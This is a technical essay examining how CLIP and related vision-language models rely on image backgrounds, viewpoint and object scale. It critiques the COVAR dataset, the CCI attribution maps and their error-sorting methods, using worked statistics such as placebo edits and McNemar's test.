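A similar score on Waterbirds doesn't imply a similar score elsewhere, either. Zaazou and Thomas also pasted people onto building sites and kitchens and had the models label each person as a man or a woman. Here the worst-group accuracy was 48.3% for CLIP and 64.2% for SigLIP 2, although the two models were almost level on Waterbirds. (The correct answers came from a larger CLIP model that saw each person on grey, so some of them may be wrong.)

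Zaazou and Thomas also made true pairs by swapping the background behind the same birds. They measured how far the average embedding moved relative to the spread of embeddings within each group. SigLIP 2's average embedding moved further than CLIP's, with a score of 36.8 compared with 30.4. But this measure doesn't show how much the labels depend on the background, since the shift may change the similarity to both class names equally.

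### COVAR's 33,000 edited photographs

Waterbirds covers only two kinds of bird and two kinds of place. In November 2025, Agarwal and colleagues published a broader set called COVAR, for "controlled variants". They chose 33 ImageNet classes, from slugs and zebras to dishwashers and submarines, and took 50 photographs of each. Emu2, a generative model that edits pictures on instruction, gave each photograph 20 new backgrounds, including a railway track, a desert, a beach, a living room and a crowded market. This produced 33,000 images. Further sets vary the viewpoint, scale and other factors.

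When CLIP ViT-B/16 chose among all 1,000 ImageNet names, its accuracy was 23.78 points lower on average with the backgrounds changed than on the original photographs. Accuracy barely fell for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. The large drop for the water ouzel is unsurprising, because CLIP had recognized this bird from the water around it. Accuracy fell little for zebras, although zebras in grassland are a standard example of a spurious correlation.

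Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test with other CLIP models and found broadly the same fragile and robust classes, with exceptions. Accuracy on barn spiders fell by about 20% with ViT-B/16 and about 80% with OpenAI's coarser ViT-B/32. They conclude that the effect comes mostly from the classes and the data rather than from a particular model. But the results may also agree because every model was tested on the same edited images. If Emu2 tended to spoil slugs when editing, every model would do badly on them.

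The paper also lists the labels that CLIP gave most often on particular backgrounds:

| Background | Most frequent labels |
|---|---|
| Railway track | bullet train, freight car, locomotive |
| Road | street sign, trailer truck, zebra |
| Desert | Arabian camel |
| Sky | airship, vulture |
| Swamp | bullfrog |
| Garden | park bench, rain barrel |
| Tropical forest | bulbul, chimpanzee |
| Rocky shore | hermit crab, water ouzel |

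Agarwal and colleagues take this list as evidence of strong associations between backgrounds and labels. The railway track row is the strongest evidence, because neither bullet trains nor freight cars are among the 33 classes. CLIP was therefore wrong whenever it gave those labels, and the track is the obvious reason. Most of the other rows are weaker evidence, because their labels are correct for some of the images. "Arabian camel" could top the desert list because CLIP recognized the 50 real camels there and gave the other animals many different wrong labels. "Zebra" may appear under "road" because CLIP recognizes zebras against almost any background.

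A better count would exclude images that show the class in question. Xiao and colleagues did this for ImageNet-9. For each insect background, they measured how often a classifier answered "insect" when the pasted object was something else. The most misleading background produced that answer for 52% of the other objects. The same calculation for COVAR would show how many slugs and dishwashers are classified as camels in the desert, compared with on a beach.

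### The missing placebo edit

The 23.78-point drop is measured between unedited photographs and edited images, so it reflects everything Emu2 did to the pictures, including blurred fur, a changed beak, an unnatural texture and any shift in the object's size. Agarwal and colleagues write that their instruction to edit only the background ensured that the object stayed the same. An instruction can't guarantee that, and the paper describes no image-by-image check of the edited objects.

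What the comparison lacks is a placebo edit. In a drug trial, patients in the control group take a pill without the active ingredient, so that any effect of taking a pill shows up in both groups. Here, the placebo is an image that has gone through the same editor and the same form of instruction but received a new version of its familiar background, such as a camel moved from one desert to another. The total drop then splits into two parts:

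original accuracy − new-background accuracy = (original accuracy − placebo accuracy) + (placebo accuracy − new-background accuracy)

The first part on the right is mostly damage from editing, and the second is the effect of changing to an unfamiliar background. In ImageNet-9, Mixed-Same is the placebo, and the two parts were 11.4 and 7.8 points for the most accurate ImageNet-trained model. The editing part can therefore be larger, but those proportions don't carry over to COVAR, which uses a different editor, different models and many more classes.

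The November 2025 paper reports no placebo edit, so its 23.78 points can't serve as an estimate of background reliance. However, COVAR may already contain many of the placebo images needed for such an estimate. Emu2 gave every class all 20 backgrounds, so COVAR includes edited images of camels in the desert, zebras on the savanna and bullfrogs in a swamp. An analyst could list each class's familiar backgrounds in advance, then compare accuracy on edited images with those backgrounds to accuracy on the other edited images.

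This control is still imperfect because Emu2 also learned from existing pictures, which probably showed more camels in deserts than in living rooms. If Emu2 distorts the camel more in the living room, the placebo won't account for the extra distortion, and the errors it causes will look like background errors. Checking the objects on plain grey would catch many of these cases.

### Counting the pairs that change

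A fall in average accuracy hides some of the changes because improvements cancel losses. In a hypothetical example, an investigator makes two edited versions of each of 1,000 photographs, one with a regenerated familiar background and one with a new background. CLIP labels 700 objects correctly on both backgrounds, 150 only on the familiar one, 50 only on the new one and 100 on neither. Accuracy falls 10 points, from 85% to 75%, but the flip rate is 20% because correctness changes in 200 pairs.

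Some of those flips come from small details that change each time the editor runs, not from the kind of background. When an object's margin is near zero, a slightly different shadow can cause a flip. To find out how often this happens, the investigator generates the familiar background again and compares the two versions.

| Result | Familiar, then new | Familiar, then familiar again (placebo) |
|---|---|---|
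| Right on both | 700 | 810 |
| Right on the first only | 150 | 40 |
| Right on the second only | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong on both | 100 | 110 |
| Fall in accuracy | 10 points | 0 points |
| Flip rate | 20% | 8% |

The placebo flip rate is 8%, so the editor's ordinary variation doesn't explain the other 12 points. The new background produces 110 more losses than the placebo but only 10 more gains, so it mostly hurts. Repeated editing alone would produce about 40 of the 50 cases where CLIP gets the object right only on the new background. If the placebo had flipped 20% of pairs, with as many gains as losses, the flip rate would not be evidence of a background effect, but the 10-point drop in accuracy would still need an explanation.

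McNemar's test is the usual significance test for paired results of this kind. It ignores the pairs in which correctness stays the same, because they don't favour either background. If the background made no difference, the 200 changed pairs should split about evenly into losses and gains. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (150 − 50)² / 200 = 50

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very poor explanation for this split. Pairing also narrows the 95% confidence interval for the drop to about 10 ± 2.7 points, compared with 10 ± 3.5 if the two sets had contained different photographs.

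The same test can compare the two flip rates, because they come from the same photographs. Suppose 30 photographs flip both with the new background and with the placebo. Then 170 flip only with the new background and 50 only with the placebo, and the statistic is (170 − 50)² / 220, or about 65.

These calculations treat every pair as independent, which would be wrong for a set like COVAR. Its 33,000 images come from only 1,650 photographs, and if a slug is half hidden in one of them, it may be hard to recognize on all 20 backgrounds. An analyst should first average the results for each photograph, or estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling photographs, keeping each one's 20 images together. Otherwise the results will look far more certain than they are.

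Counting flips in correctness also misses changes that don't affect whether CLIP is right. Among the 100 objects CLIP gets wrong on both backgrounds, some predictions may change from "cougar" to "freight car". Among the 700 it gets right on both, the margin may shrink from 0.03 to 0.001, so that another small change would cause an error. Recording the margin for every image lets the investigator measure these changes and compare their typical size with that of the changes the placebo produces.

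## Finding the image region that produced the label

Swapping backgrounds requires making new images, which can damage the object. Attribution avoids this by using the original photograph. It produces a heat map showing how much each region contributed to an output, such as the image's similarity to "croquet ball". In the croquet-ball photograph, which ImageNet labels "park bench", the heat map for "croquet ball" highlighted the grass. Such a map gives a developer reason to suspect the background.

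Attribution methods often highlight different regions of the same image. Agarwal and colleagues show a photograph of a slug for which one method highlights the whole animal, while several others mark scattered spots. An investigator needs to know how the methods produce heat maps, and whether the maps match the model's behaviour, before using them to count background errors.

### Attention, similarity and gradients

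The simplest map plots the attention weights in the last layer, which determine how much the CLS token takes from each patch. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that these weights are typically extremely sparse in CLIP and can produce confusing maps. The weights also don't depend on the class name, because the text never enters the image encoder, so the map would be the same for "park bench" and "croquet ball".

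Methods such as MaskCLIP and CLIPSurgery compare each patch's features with the embedding of the class name. But a patch's features can be close to that embedding without affecting the score, because CLIP computes the score only from the last layer's output for the CLS token.

Grad-ECLIP, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, uses gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. In an attention layer, each patch offers the CLS token a list of numbers called its value. Grad-ECLIP scores a patch roughly as follows:

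heat of patch *i* = λ*ᵢ* × (*w*₁*v*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*v*ᵢ₂ + …)

The *v*'s are the entries of the patch's value vector, and each *w* comes from the gradient of the image-text similarity for the same entry. The factor λ*ᵢ* is a softened attention weight, which compensates for the sparseness of the original weights. A patch gets a high score if the CLS token attends to it and its value raises the similarity.

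Gradients describe the effect of very small changes. Perturbation methods remove a whole region and measure how far the score falls, which is closer to testing whether CLIP would have given the same label without that region. As with blank backgrounds, the result can depend on what replaces the removed region.

### Cluster-based Concept Importance

Agarwal and colleagues designed Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), a perturbation method that leaves the pixels unchanged. It first divides the patches into *K* groups by their embeddings, using K-means, a standard clustering algorithm that repeatedly assigns each patch to the group with the nearest average embedding and then updates the averages. Patches of grass on opposite sides of a zebra can therefore end up in the same group. Agarwal and colleagues used seven groups and found that map quality changed little between three and ten.

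CCI then blocks one cluster at a time. In an attention operation, each entry computes a score for every other entry, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of patch *j* = exp(score of *j*) / sum of exp(score) over all entries

CCI replaces the scores of all patches in the blocked cluster with −∞. Since exp(−∞) is zero, those patches get no weight, and all the weight goes to the remaining entries. The CLS token can no longer receive information from the cluster, although the photograph is unchanged.

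Let *s* be the original cosine similarity between the image and the class name, and *s*ₖ the similarity with cluster *k* blocked. The cluster's importance is the fall in similarity, which CCI divides by the total for all clusters:

Δ*s*ₖ = *s* − *s*ₖ

*w*ₖ = Δ*s*ₖ / (Δ*s*₁ + … + Δ*s*_K)

CCI draws the map by giving each patch the weight of its cluster. In an invented example, a photograph of a zebra has four clusters and a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a zebra".

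| Blocked cluster | Similarity left | Fall | Weight in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped body | 0.22 | 0.08 | 67% |
| Head | 0.27 | 0.03 | 25% |
| Grass | 0.29 | 0.01 | 8% |
| Sky | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0% |

The weights always add up to 100%, so a map looks equally definite whether the falls total 0.12 or 0.002. Anyone using CCI should therefore record the falls too. Blocking one cluster at a time can also miss a cue that appears in two clusters. If K-means splits the savanna into dry grass and green grass, and either is enough to suggest "zebra", blocking one leaves the other in place and both get low weights. Blocking all the background clusters together would show their combined effect.

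Agarwal and colleagues give conflicting accounts of where the blocking takes place. In the original paper and a 2026 workshop version, they describe applying it in every layer. But in the supplement to the conference paper, they describe applying it only in the encoder's final block, which saves time because the earlier layers need to run only once.

By the final layer, attention has mixed information across patches. A patch on a duck carries some information about the lake, and the CLS token has received information from the lake since the first layer. Zhao and colleagues derive an approximation in which the image embedding is a sum of contributions from each layer. Blocking the lake in the final layer removes only the lake's direct part of that layer's contribution. The same is true of blocking the duck, so the balance between the two could shift either way. Blocking in every layer is safer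 for measuring background reliance.

### Testing a map by deleting pixels

If a map is faithful, removing its hottest regions should quickly make the model fail. The deletion test replaces an image's pixels with random noise, hottest first, about 0.5% of the image at a time. After 100 steps, roughly half the image is noise. Agarwal and colleagues recorded CLIP's accuracy at each step and calculated the area under the curve. If the steps are scaled to run from 0 to 1, this area is the average accuracy during the deletion. A low value means that the map highlighted pixels CLIP needed.

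The insertion test works in the opposite direction. It starts from a blank canvas and reveals the hottest pixels first, so a good map should let accuracy rise quickly and produce a large area. These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet's validation images, with maps for the true class:

| Method | Deletion, top-1 (lower is better) | Insertion, top-1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.3831 | 0.2492 |
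| MaskCLIP | 0.2848 | 0.3335 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.3115 | 0.3832 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.2464 | 0.3838 |
| CCI | 0.1809 | 0.4175 |

CCI does best on both tests. It also does best when the maps explain the predicted class instead of the true one, scoring 0.1789 on deletion against Grad-ECLIP's 0.2543, and 0.3893 on insertion against 0.3672. Agarwal and colleagues also tried it on chest X-rays with a medical version of CLIP, where it again beat Grad-ECLIP on both tests.

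These scores are a good reason to prefer CCI to the other methods, but they mostly validate its maps for photographs that CLIP labels correctly. A mislabeled photograph starts the deletion test at zero accuracy, so deleting pixels can't lower its score even if the map is good. The maps used to sort errors come from these mislabeled photographs. A more relevant test would delete the hottest pixels in the map for the wrong label and measure how quickly CLIP stops predicting that label.

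Agarwal and colleagues also asked 41 people which of several maps best highlighted the features that distinguish the target class, and the participants preferred CCI's map in 91.2% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence than the deletion test. People know that a bear's face distinguishes it from other animals, so they will tend to prefer a map that covers the face, even if CLIP relied on the snow.

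Participants in the same study also rated how well Emu2's edits had preserved the main object, giving an average of 4.86 on a scale from 1 to 5. Obvious damage from editing is therefore unlikely to explain most of COVAR's 23.78-point drop in accuracy. But a change in texture that people overlook could still affect CLIP, so the ratings don't replace a placebo edit.

### How an error becomes "background-driven"

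To count background errors, Agarwal and colleagues had to assign each heat map to a category. They first separated the foreground from the background with GroundedSAM, a tool that finds and outlines the things named in a text prompt. The prompt was the class name followed by "foreground objects". They then computed CCI's map for the class CLIP had predicted, because they wanted to explain the wrong answer, and compared that map with the foreground and background masks.

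The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), a standard measure of overlap:

IoU = area that two regions share / area that they cover together

Intersection over union (IoU) ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions. An error counts as background-driven if the highlighted region of the heatmap mainly overlaps the background, and as foreground-driven otherwise. Foreground-driven errors include confusion between similar animals.

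GroundedSAM's masks are good, with an average IoU of 0.93 with the reference masks across 12,419 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with human-checked outlines. The comparison with the heat map is the weaker step. An IoU needs a region with a definite edge, so computing one requires a threshold for how hot a patch must be to count. The November 2025 paper gives no threshold, and a different one could move some errors into the other category.

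### Shares of errors and shares of images

Agarwal and colleagues found that backgrounds drove 9.1% of CLIP ViT-B/16's errors on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimal. The share hardly differed between CounterAnimal's easy and hard groups, at 6.23% and 7.26%. It should be much higher in the hard group if unusual backgrounds caused most of that group's extra errors.

It's not entirely clear from the wording whether these are percentages of errors or of all images, but the paper's tables help settle it. On COVAR's images with changed backgrounds, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 gets 47.8% of labels wrong. The tables give 15.6% for background-driven errors and 43.7% for fine-grained confusion. These add up to 59.3%, which is more than the 47.8% error rate, so they can't both be shares of all images. In a poster for the 2026 workshop, Agarwal and colleagues describe background-driven errors as a small fraction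 of "overall prediction failures", which supports reading their figure as a share of errors.

To convert a share of errors to a share of images, multiply it by the error rate:

| CounterAnimal, CLIP ViT-B/16 | Easy group | Hard group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong labels, share of images | 32.1% | 46.6% | 14.5 points |
| Background-driven, share of errors | 6.23% | 7.26% | 1.0 point |
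| Background-driven, share of images | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.4 points |
| Other wrong labels, share of images | 30.1% | 43.2% | 13.1 points |

By this method, background-driven errors account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap, or about a tenth. They are about two-thirds more common in the hard group, even though they make up nearly the same share of errors in both groups. But they start from such a low rate that the increase hardly affects overall accuracy.

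Wang and colleagues reported lower error rates for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, 26.9% and 43.4%. A different prompt or way of averaging could explain the discrepancy. With their error rates and the same shares, errors caused by the background would account for about 1.5 points of a 16.5-point gap, so the conclusion hardly changes. Agarwal and colleagues again attributed many of the errors to viewpoint, scale and similar classes when they published the paper at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2026.

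On COVAR's images with changed backgrounds, background-driven errors make up 15.6% of CLIP's errors, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal. These errors occur on 7.5% of the images, so they could explain at most 7.5 points of the 23.78-point drop, even if CLIP made none on the original photographs. The other 16 points must come from damage to the images or from effects of the background that this way of sorting errors misses.

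Comparisons between models also require converting the share of errors into a share of all labels. On the same images, background-driven errors make up 7.3% of the labels from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 5.5% of those from a much larger CLIP model, a ViT-H trained on DFN-5B and tested at 378 pixels. They make up a slightly larger share of the ViT-H's errors (15.9%, compared with 14.0% for the ViT-B/32), but the ViT-H makes far fewer errors overall.

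### How the map can miss the background

CCI's map shows which image regions contribute to the similarity with one class name, but the label depends on the margin between that similarity and the similarities with other class names. A region that contributes little to the mapped similarity can therefore still determine the label.

When CLIP labelled a jaguar "cheetah", the heatmap highlighted the animal. The invented numbers below show how the grass around such a jaguar could still cause the wrong label.

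| Image | Similarity to "cheetah" | Similarity to "jaguar" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 0.300 | 0.295 | cheetah |
| Grass blocked | 0.288 | 0.293 | jaguar |
| Animal blocked | 0.220 | 0.210 | cheetah |

Blocking the animal lowers the similarity to "cheetah" by 0.080, while blocking the grass lowers it by only 0.012. CCI would therefore put 87% of the heat on the animal, and the error would count as foreground-driven. But CLIP gets the label right when the grass is blocked, because the animal's spots and face raise the similarity to "jaguar" slightly more than to "cheetah", while the grass adds little to either but more to "cheetah".

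A small change to the method would reveal this. For each cluster, the investigator can calculate

contribution to the error = fall in similarity to the wrong name − fall in similarity to the true name

For the grass, the difference is 0.012 − 0.002 = +0.010, and for the animal it is 0.080 − 0.085 = −0.005. A map of these differences would show that the grass makes the label "cheetah" more likely and the animal makes it less likely. The map takes almost no extra computation, because the program can compare the embedding of each blocked image with both names.

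The original map is more reliable when the predicted class looks nothing like the object. In the supplement, Agarwal and colleagues describe photographs of cars in water that CLIP labelled as ships, where the map highlighted the water and sky. A car looks little like a ship, so most of the similarity to "ship" must come from elsewhere in the image. The method is therefore best at catching absurd errors, such as a bench labelled "croquet ball", and can miss the background's contribution to plausible ones. Many of the animals in CounterAnimal closely resemble other ImageNet classes, so the 6.7% could be well below the share of errors that a different background would correct.

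GroundedSAM's prompt also lowers the figure, because "foreground objects" can include things other than the animal. Agarwal and colleagues chose this wording so that the mask would include distracting objects, such as a bucket in a photograph of a polar bear that CLIP labelled "bucket". The wording suits separating objects from scenery, but some of CounterAnimal's backgrounds are objects too, such as the hand in some of the dung beetle photographs. If GroundedSAM includes the hand in the foreground, an error caused by the hand will count as foreground-driven. The high agreement on ImageNet-S suggests that extra objects are uncommon in typical photographs, though they may be more common in the ones CLIP gets wrong.

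Object size also matters, because IoU penalizes a small hot region for failing to cover a large mask. Suppose 16 patches are hot, 12 on the background and 4 on the object, and we assign the error to the mask with the higher IoU.

| Object's size, out of 196 patches | IoU with foreground | IoU with background | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 patches | 4/28 = 0.14 | 12/184 = 0.07 | foreground-driven |
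| 98 patches | 4/110 = 0.04 | 12/102 = 0.12 | background-driven |

Three-quarters of the hot patches lie on the background in both cases, but the category changes with the object's size. Reporting the share of heat that falls on the background would avoid this problem. This figure should appear next to the share of the image that the background occupies, since even randomly placed heat would fall mostly on the background when the object is small.

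### Heat maps compared with changed backgrounds

Experiments that alter the background directly sometimes find much larger effects than the maps suggest. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise to regions that contained features known to be spurious for a class. For one background feature of loggerhead turtles, the noise cut the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 84.6% to 30.8% and that of ResNet-50 from 96.9% to 23.1%. This shows that CLIP can lose most of its accuracy on a class when only a background region changes. The result is weak evidence of how often backgrounds matter, because it covers one class and one feature, and noise near the turtle might also obscure its outline.

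Ranasinghe and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP correctly labelled 88.3% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset against water backgrounds and 70.1% against land, so its error rate rose from 11.7% to 29.9%. If the birds in the two groups are equally recognizable, the change of background accounts for 18.2 of those 29.9 points, or about 61% of the errors on land. For landbirds, the error rate rose from 0.9% on land to 9.5% on water, so under the same assumption the background accounts for about 90% of the errors on water.

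When Agarwal and colleagues applied CCI to misclassified Waterbirds images, the average attention on the background was only 0.1639. They count this as a success because TextSpan, an earlier method that describes CLIP's components in words, gave 0.0423. If the figure is the share of heat on the background, about 84% of the heat fell on the birds. The two papers may have used different CLIP models and prompts, and the share of heat on the background doesn't measure the share of errors it causes. But the contrast is what we would expect from the jaguar example, with the bird supplying most of the similarity to either name and the water or land deciding between them.

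Attribution can also identify components inside the model instead of regions in the image, as *From What to How* did. The paper tested the spurious cues it found by using AUROC to measure how well CLIP's scores separate images of the true class from distractor images that show the cue. AUROC is the probability that a random image of the true class scores higher than a random distractor. If CLIP recognized polar bears only by snow, its AUROC would be close to 0.5 with snowy landscapes as distractors. CLIP was more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. Testing with distractors that don't contain the animal can reveal an association even if the animal would dominate the heat map, but AUROC doesn't measure how many errors the association causes in ordinary photographs.

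Removing the background gives mixed support to CCI's estimate that background-driven errors explain only about a tenth of the CounterAnimal gap. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* found that the gap barely changed for two large CLIP models, which fits that estimate, but shrank by over 40% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. None of these models is the ViT-B/16 used in the CCI analysis. Sorting that model's errors by CCI and then replacing the backgrounds in the same photographs would show how many of its "foreground-driven" errors a new background corrects.

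## Testing for viewpoint and scale errors

When CLIP still mislabels an object on a new background, the cause may be the object's angle or its size in the frame. Each can be tested like the background, by changing it alone and comparing the labels and margins. These tests are harder to carry out than a background swap because turning an object reveals sides that the photograph doesn't show, and shrinking it leaves more of the frame to the background.

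Researchers knew before CLIP that viewpoint and scale matter. In *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), an operator moved objects back and forth in front of a robot's camera, and the network failed mostly when the object was far away. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected photographs with random backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which it shares with ImageNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Models of the time did 40–45% worse on *ObjectNet* than on other benchmarks.

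ObjectNet varies everything at once, so nobody could say how much of the drop in accuracy came from each factor. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) objected that the test ran classifiers on cluttered scenes instead of on a box around each object. Classifying the objects in isolation shrinks the drop substantially, which *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) describes as evidence that much of the drop came from the background. But cropping to a box also enlarges the object and removes its neighbours, so the improvement could equally be an effect of scale.

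### Turning the object

A rendered 3D model gives the most control, because the investigator can fix the light, distance and background and turn only the object. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a collection of annotated 3D objects, rendered each object in one subset from 12 random orientations against a plain background in ImageNet's average colour. A ResNet-50 labelled 21.4% of these images correctly, but 43.9% of the objects were labelled correctly from at least one orientation. The paper treats the higher figure as the accuracy for a familiar view, but taking the best of 12 attempts inflates any model's score, as picking the best background does in CounterAnimal. It is safer to decide which view is familiar before running the model.

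*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of rotation on object recognition. The study rendered 3D models from 51 ImageNet categories upright and turned, with no background, so only the rotation could explain a difference in accuracy. People and AI models chose between two names for each picture. With unlimited time, people named 98.9% of the turned objects correctly, compared with 70.1% for the best of five image classifiers. SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, also did significantly worse on turned objects than on upright ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's general-purpose model for images and text, scored 97.7%.

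The researchers picked nearly half of the turned pictures because another network had misclassified them, so these scores are lower than random poses would give. On the other turned pictures, the best classifier scored 82%. The human score shows that the turned pictures still contain enough information to name the object.

Some views don't. A painting seen exactly edge-on is a thin strip, and no amount of training would let a model name it. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, separate these "accidental" views from views that are merely unfamiliar, such as a mattress seen from the front, which can look like a closed laptop. For each view *v*, they measured how much the embedding changes when the camera moves slightly:

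instability of *v* = average of (1 − cos(embedding of *v*, embedding of a neighbouring view))

The researchers called the 3% of views with the highest scores unstable and used clustering to separate the accidental views from the unfamiliar ones. They then tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on rendered household objects and on everyday objects that people had filmed from all sides. The rendered categories overlap, so it is fairer to check whether the true name is among CLIP's five best guesses for those objects.

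| View | Rendered objects, true name in top five | Filmed objects, true name first |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 68.74% | 78.58% |
| Unfamiliar | 42.56% | 68.45% |
| Accidental | 3.00% | 48.36% |

The drops are large, but they concern a small fraction of the angles from which someone could photograph an object. CLIP's clusters also separate accidental views from others only roughly. On a balanced set of the two, they agreed with a human annotator 68.84% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In the filmed set, some unstable views were blurred or partly blocked, which are separate problems from angle.

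Renders can look artificial. Photographing a real object on a turntable avoids this problem, but is impractical for live animals such as zebras. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) used this method with toy figures of an elephant, a giraffe and a stegosaurus, and compared CLIP ViT-B/32's embeddings of the photos with those of ten text descriptions. Orientation had a statistically significant effect on the similarities, but this is weak evidence about errors because a similarity can change reliably without changing the label.

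Changing the prompt is another easy way to test for viewpoint errors. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), CLIP came close to its ImageNet accuracy on upright objects and did worse on objects in unusual poses. Adding words such as "rotated" or "upside-down" to the prompts helped. If such a word corrects a label, the image embedding contains enough information to identify the object, and the error arose partly because the plain prompt matches the usual pose better.

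### Changing only the size

To change only the object's size, the investigator needs a picture of the scene without the object. They can then cut the object out of its photograph and paste it at several sizes onto the same spot in that picture. The background unavoidably covers more patches as the object shrinks, but the scene stays the same.

Photographs in which the object happens to be small are a poor substitute, because a small object is often not the main subject. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) lists the categories that CLIP recognizes worst. They are inconspicuous things, or things that usually appear alongside others, and CLIP tends to name a more prominent object instead. This would look like a scale failure in a test that recorded only object size, but the cause may be the competing object.

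The object's position has to stay fixed as well. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* measured the effects of size and position separately by placing small pictures from three standard datasets, with ten classes from each, on texture backgrounds. The smallest pictures were 32 pixels across in a 224-pixel image, filling one cell of a seven-by-seven grid. In the central cell, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 labelled 19.1% of them correctly and its ViT-L/14 labelled 30.5%. Guessing among ten names would score 10%. In the outer ring of cells, accuracy was 3.4 points lower for ViT-B/32 and 4.5 points lower for ViT-L/14.

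A texture has little in it to suggest "truck" or "sushi", so CLIP can misclassify a small object even without misleading scenery. It's less clear whether this happens because shrinking the image removes detail or because the object covers too few patches. Images in CIFAR-10, one of the three datasets, are only 32 pixels wide, so fitting them into one cell discards no detail. If CLIP failed on those too, the problem would be too few patches. The paper averages the three datasets, so its results don't show whether CLIP failed on CIFAR-10.

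### COVAR's eleven variants

COVAR tests viewpoint and scale on the same objects. Starting from the 33,000 images with new backgrounds, Agarwal and colleagues made 11 further versions of each, which brought the total to 396,000. They made them as follows:

- For two new viewpoints, they used Zero123++, a generative model that draws an object from other angles. It produces six views, and they picked two at random.
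- For four smaller scales, they placed the picture in the middle of a larger canvas and had Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draw the surroundings. This is called outpainting, and the largest canvas was 8 times the original size.
- The other five are a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a rotation of up to 45 degrees, a central crop that keeps 60–90% of the area, and a shift of up to 20% in each direction. Stable Diffusion filled the gaps that the rotation and the shift left at the borders.

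These are the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The last column follows from the other two.

| Variant | Accuracy | Background-driven, share of errors | Background-driven, share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| Horizontal flip | 52.3% | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| Shift | 51.7% | 14.0% | 6.8% |
| Crop | 54.8% | 13.1% | 5.9% |
| Vertical flip | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |
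| Rotation | 42.6% | 16.0% | 9.2% |
| New viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Reduced scale | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

A new viewpoint and a smaller scale each cut accuracy by about half. The background causes a third of the errors at the smaller scale but only a sixth of those from a new viewpoint, a difference that the accuracies alone don't show.

Agarwal and colleagues write in one passage that viewpoint changes raise the proportion of errors caused by the background, and in another that this proportion remains stable. For this model, it rises only slightly, from 15.6% to 16.8%. They conclude that viewpoint errors reflect a general lack of robustness more than spurious correlations. As a share of all images, however, background-driven errors rise by about two-thirds, from 7.5% to 12.4%, because CLIP makes many more errors of every kind. By the same calculation, the share rises for all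 18 models in the paper.

Splitting the wrong labels into three groups shows where the extra errors come from:

| Share of images | New background only | New viewpoint | Reduced scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-driven | 7.5% | 12.4% | 25.4% |
| Evidence on the foreground, label similar to the true class | 20.9% | 23.1% | 17.8% |
| Evidence on the foreground, label not similar | 19.5% | 38.4% | 31.8% |

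A new viewpoint lowers accuracy by 26 points, and about 19 of those come from errors in the bottom row, where CLIP's evidence still lies on the foreground but it names something quite unlike the true class, as with the mattress and the laptop. Reducing the scale lowers accuracy by 27 points, 18 of them from background-driven errors. Confusion with similar classes becomes slightly rarer at reduced scale, probably because telling a chimpanzee from a siamang requires details that a tiny picture doesn't contain.

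In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, 12 of the 18 models are less accurate with new viewpoints than at reduced scale. Accuracy averaged over all the models is 29.7% with new viewpoints and 31.1% at reduced scale. The gap is widest for a SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 with 384-pixel input, which scores 31.0% with new viewpoints and 37.8% at reduced scale. These figures don't generally support the paper's claim that scale is the hardest of the changes. However, reduced scale causes far more background-driven errors than the other changes, and it lowers accuracy on all 33 classes by at least about 25% from the original ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy on zebras, for example, drops by only about 5% on average under the other changes, but by almost 30% at reduced scale.

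The shifted images are a partial control for the effects of outpainting, because Stable Diffusion drew part of them too and accuracy fell by only half a point. But it drew at most 36% of the frame in those images, compared with about 98% on a canvas eight times as wide. The vertical flip is the cleanest test of an unusual orientation because it redraws nothing, although it turns the scene upside down along with the object.

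The flip also casts some doubt on the viewpoint results. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 loses 17.0 points under the flip, while the most accurate model, the ViT-H with 378-pixel input, loses only 10.2. If the generated views tested the same weakness, the ViT-H should lose less on them too, but it loses 28.5 points, slightly more than the ViT-B/16's 26.1. This may be because a new viewpoint, unlike a flip, can hide part of the object. But faults in the generated pictures would also produce a drop that better models can't avoid.

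### Do the generated views show the same object?

Zero123++ draws six views of the object, at 30, 90, 150, 210, 270 and 330 degrees from the original camera position. The views at 150 and 210 degrees are nearly from behind. If two of the six views are picked at random for each photograph, 60% of the photographs get at least one of these. When the photograph shows a camel's face, the model has to invent most of the camel's back.

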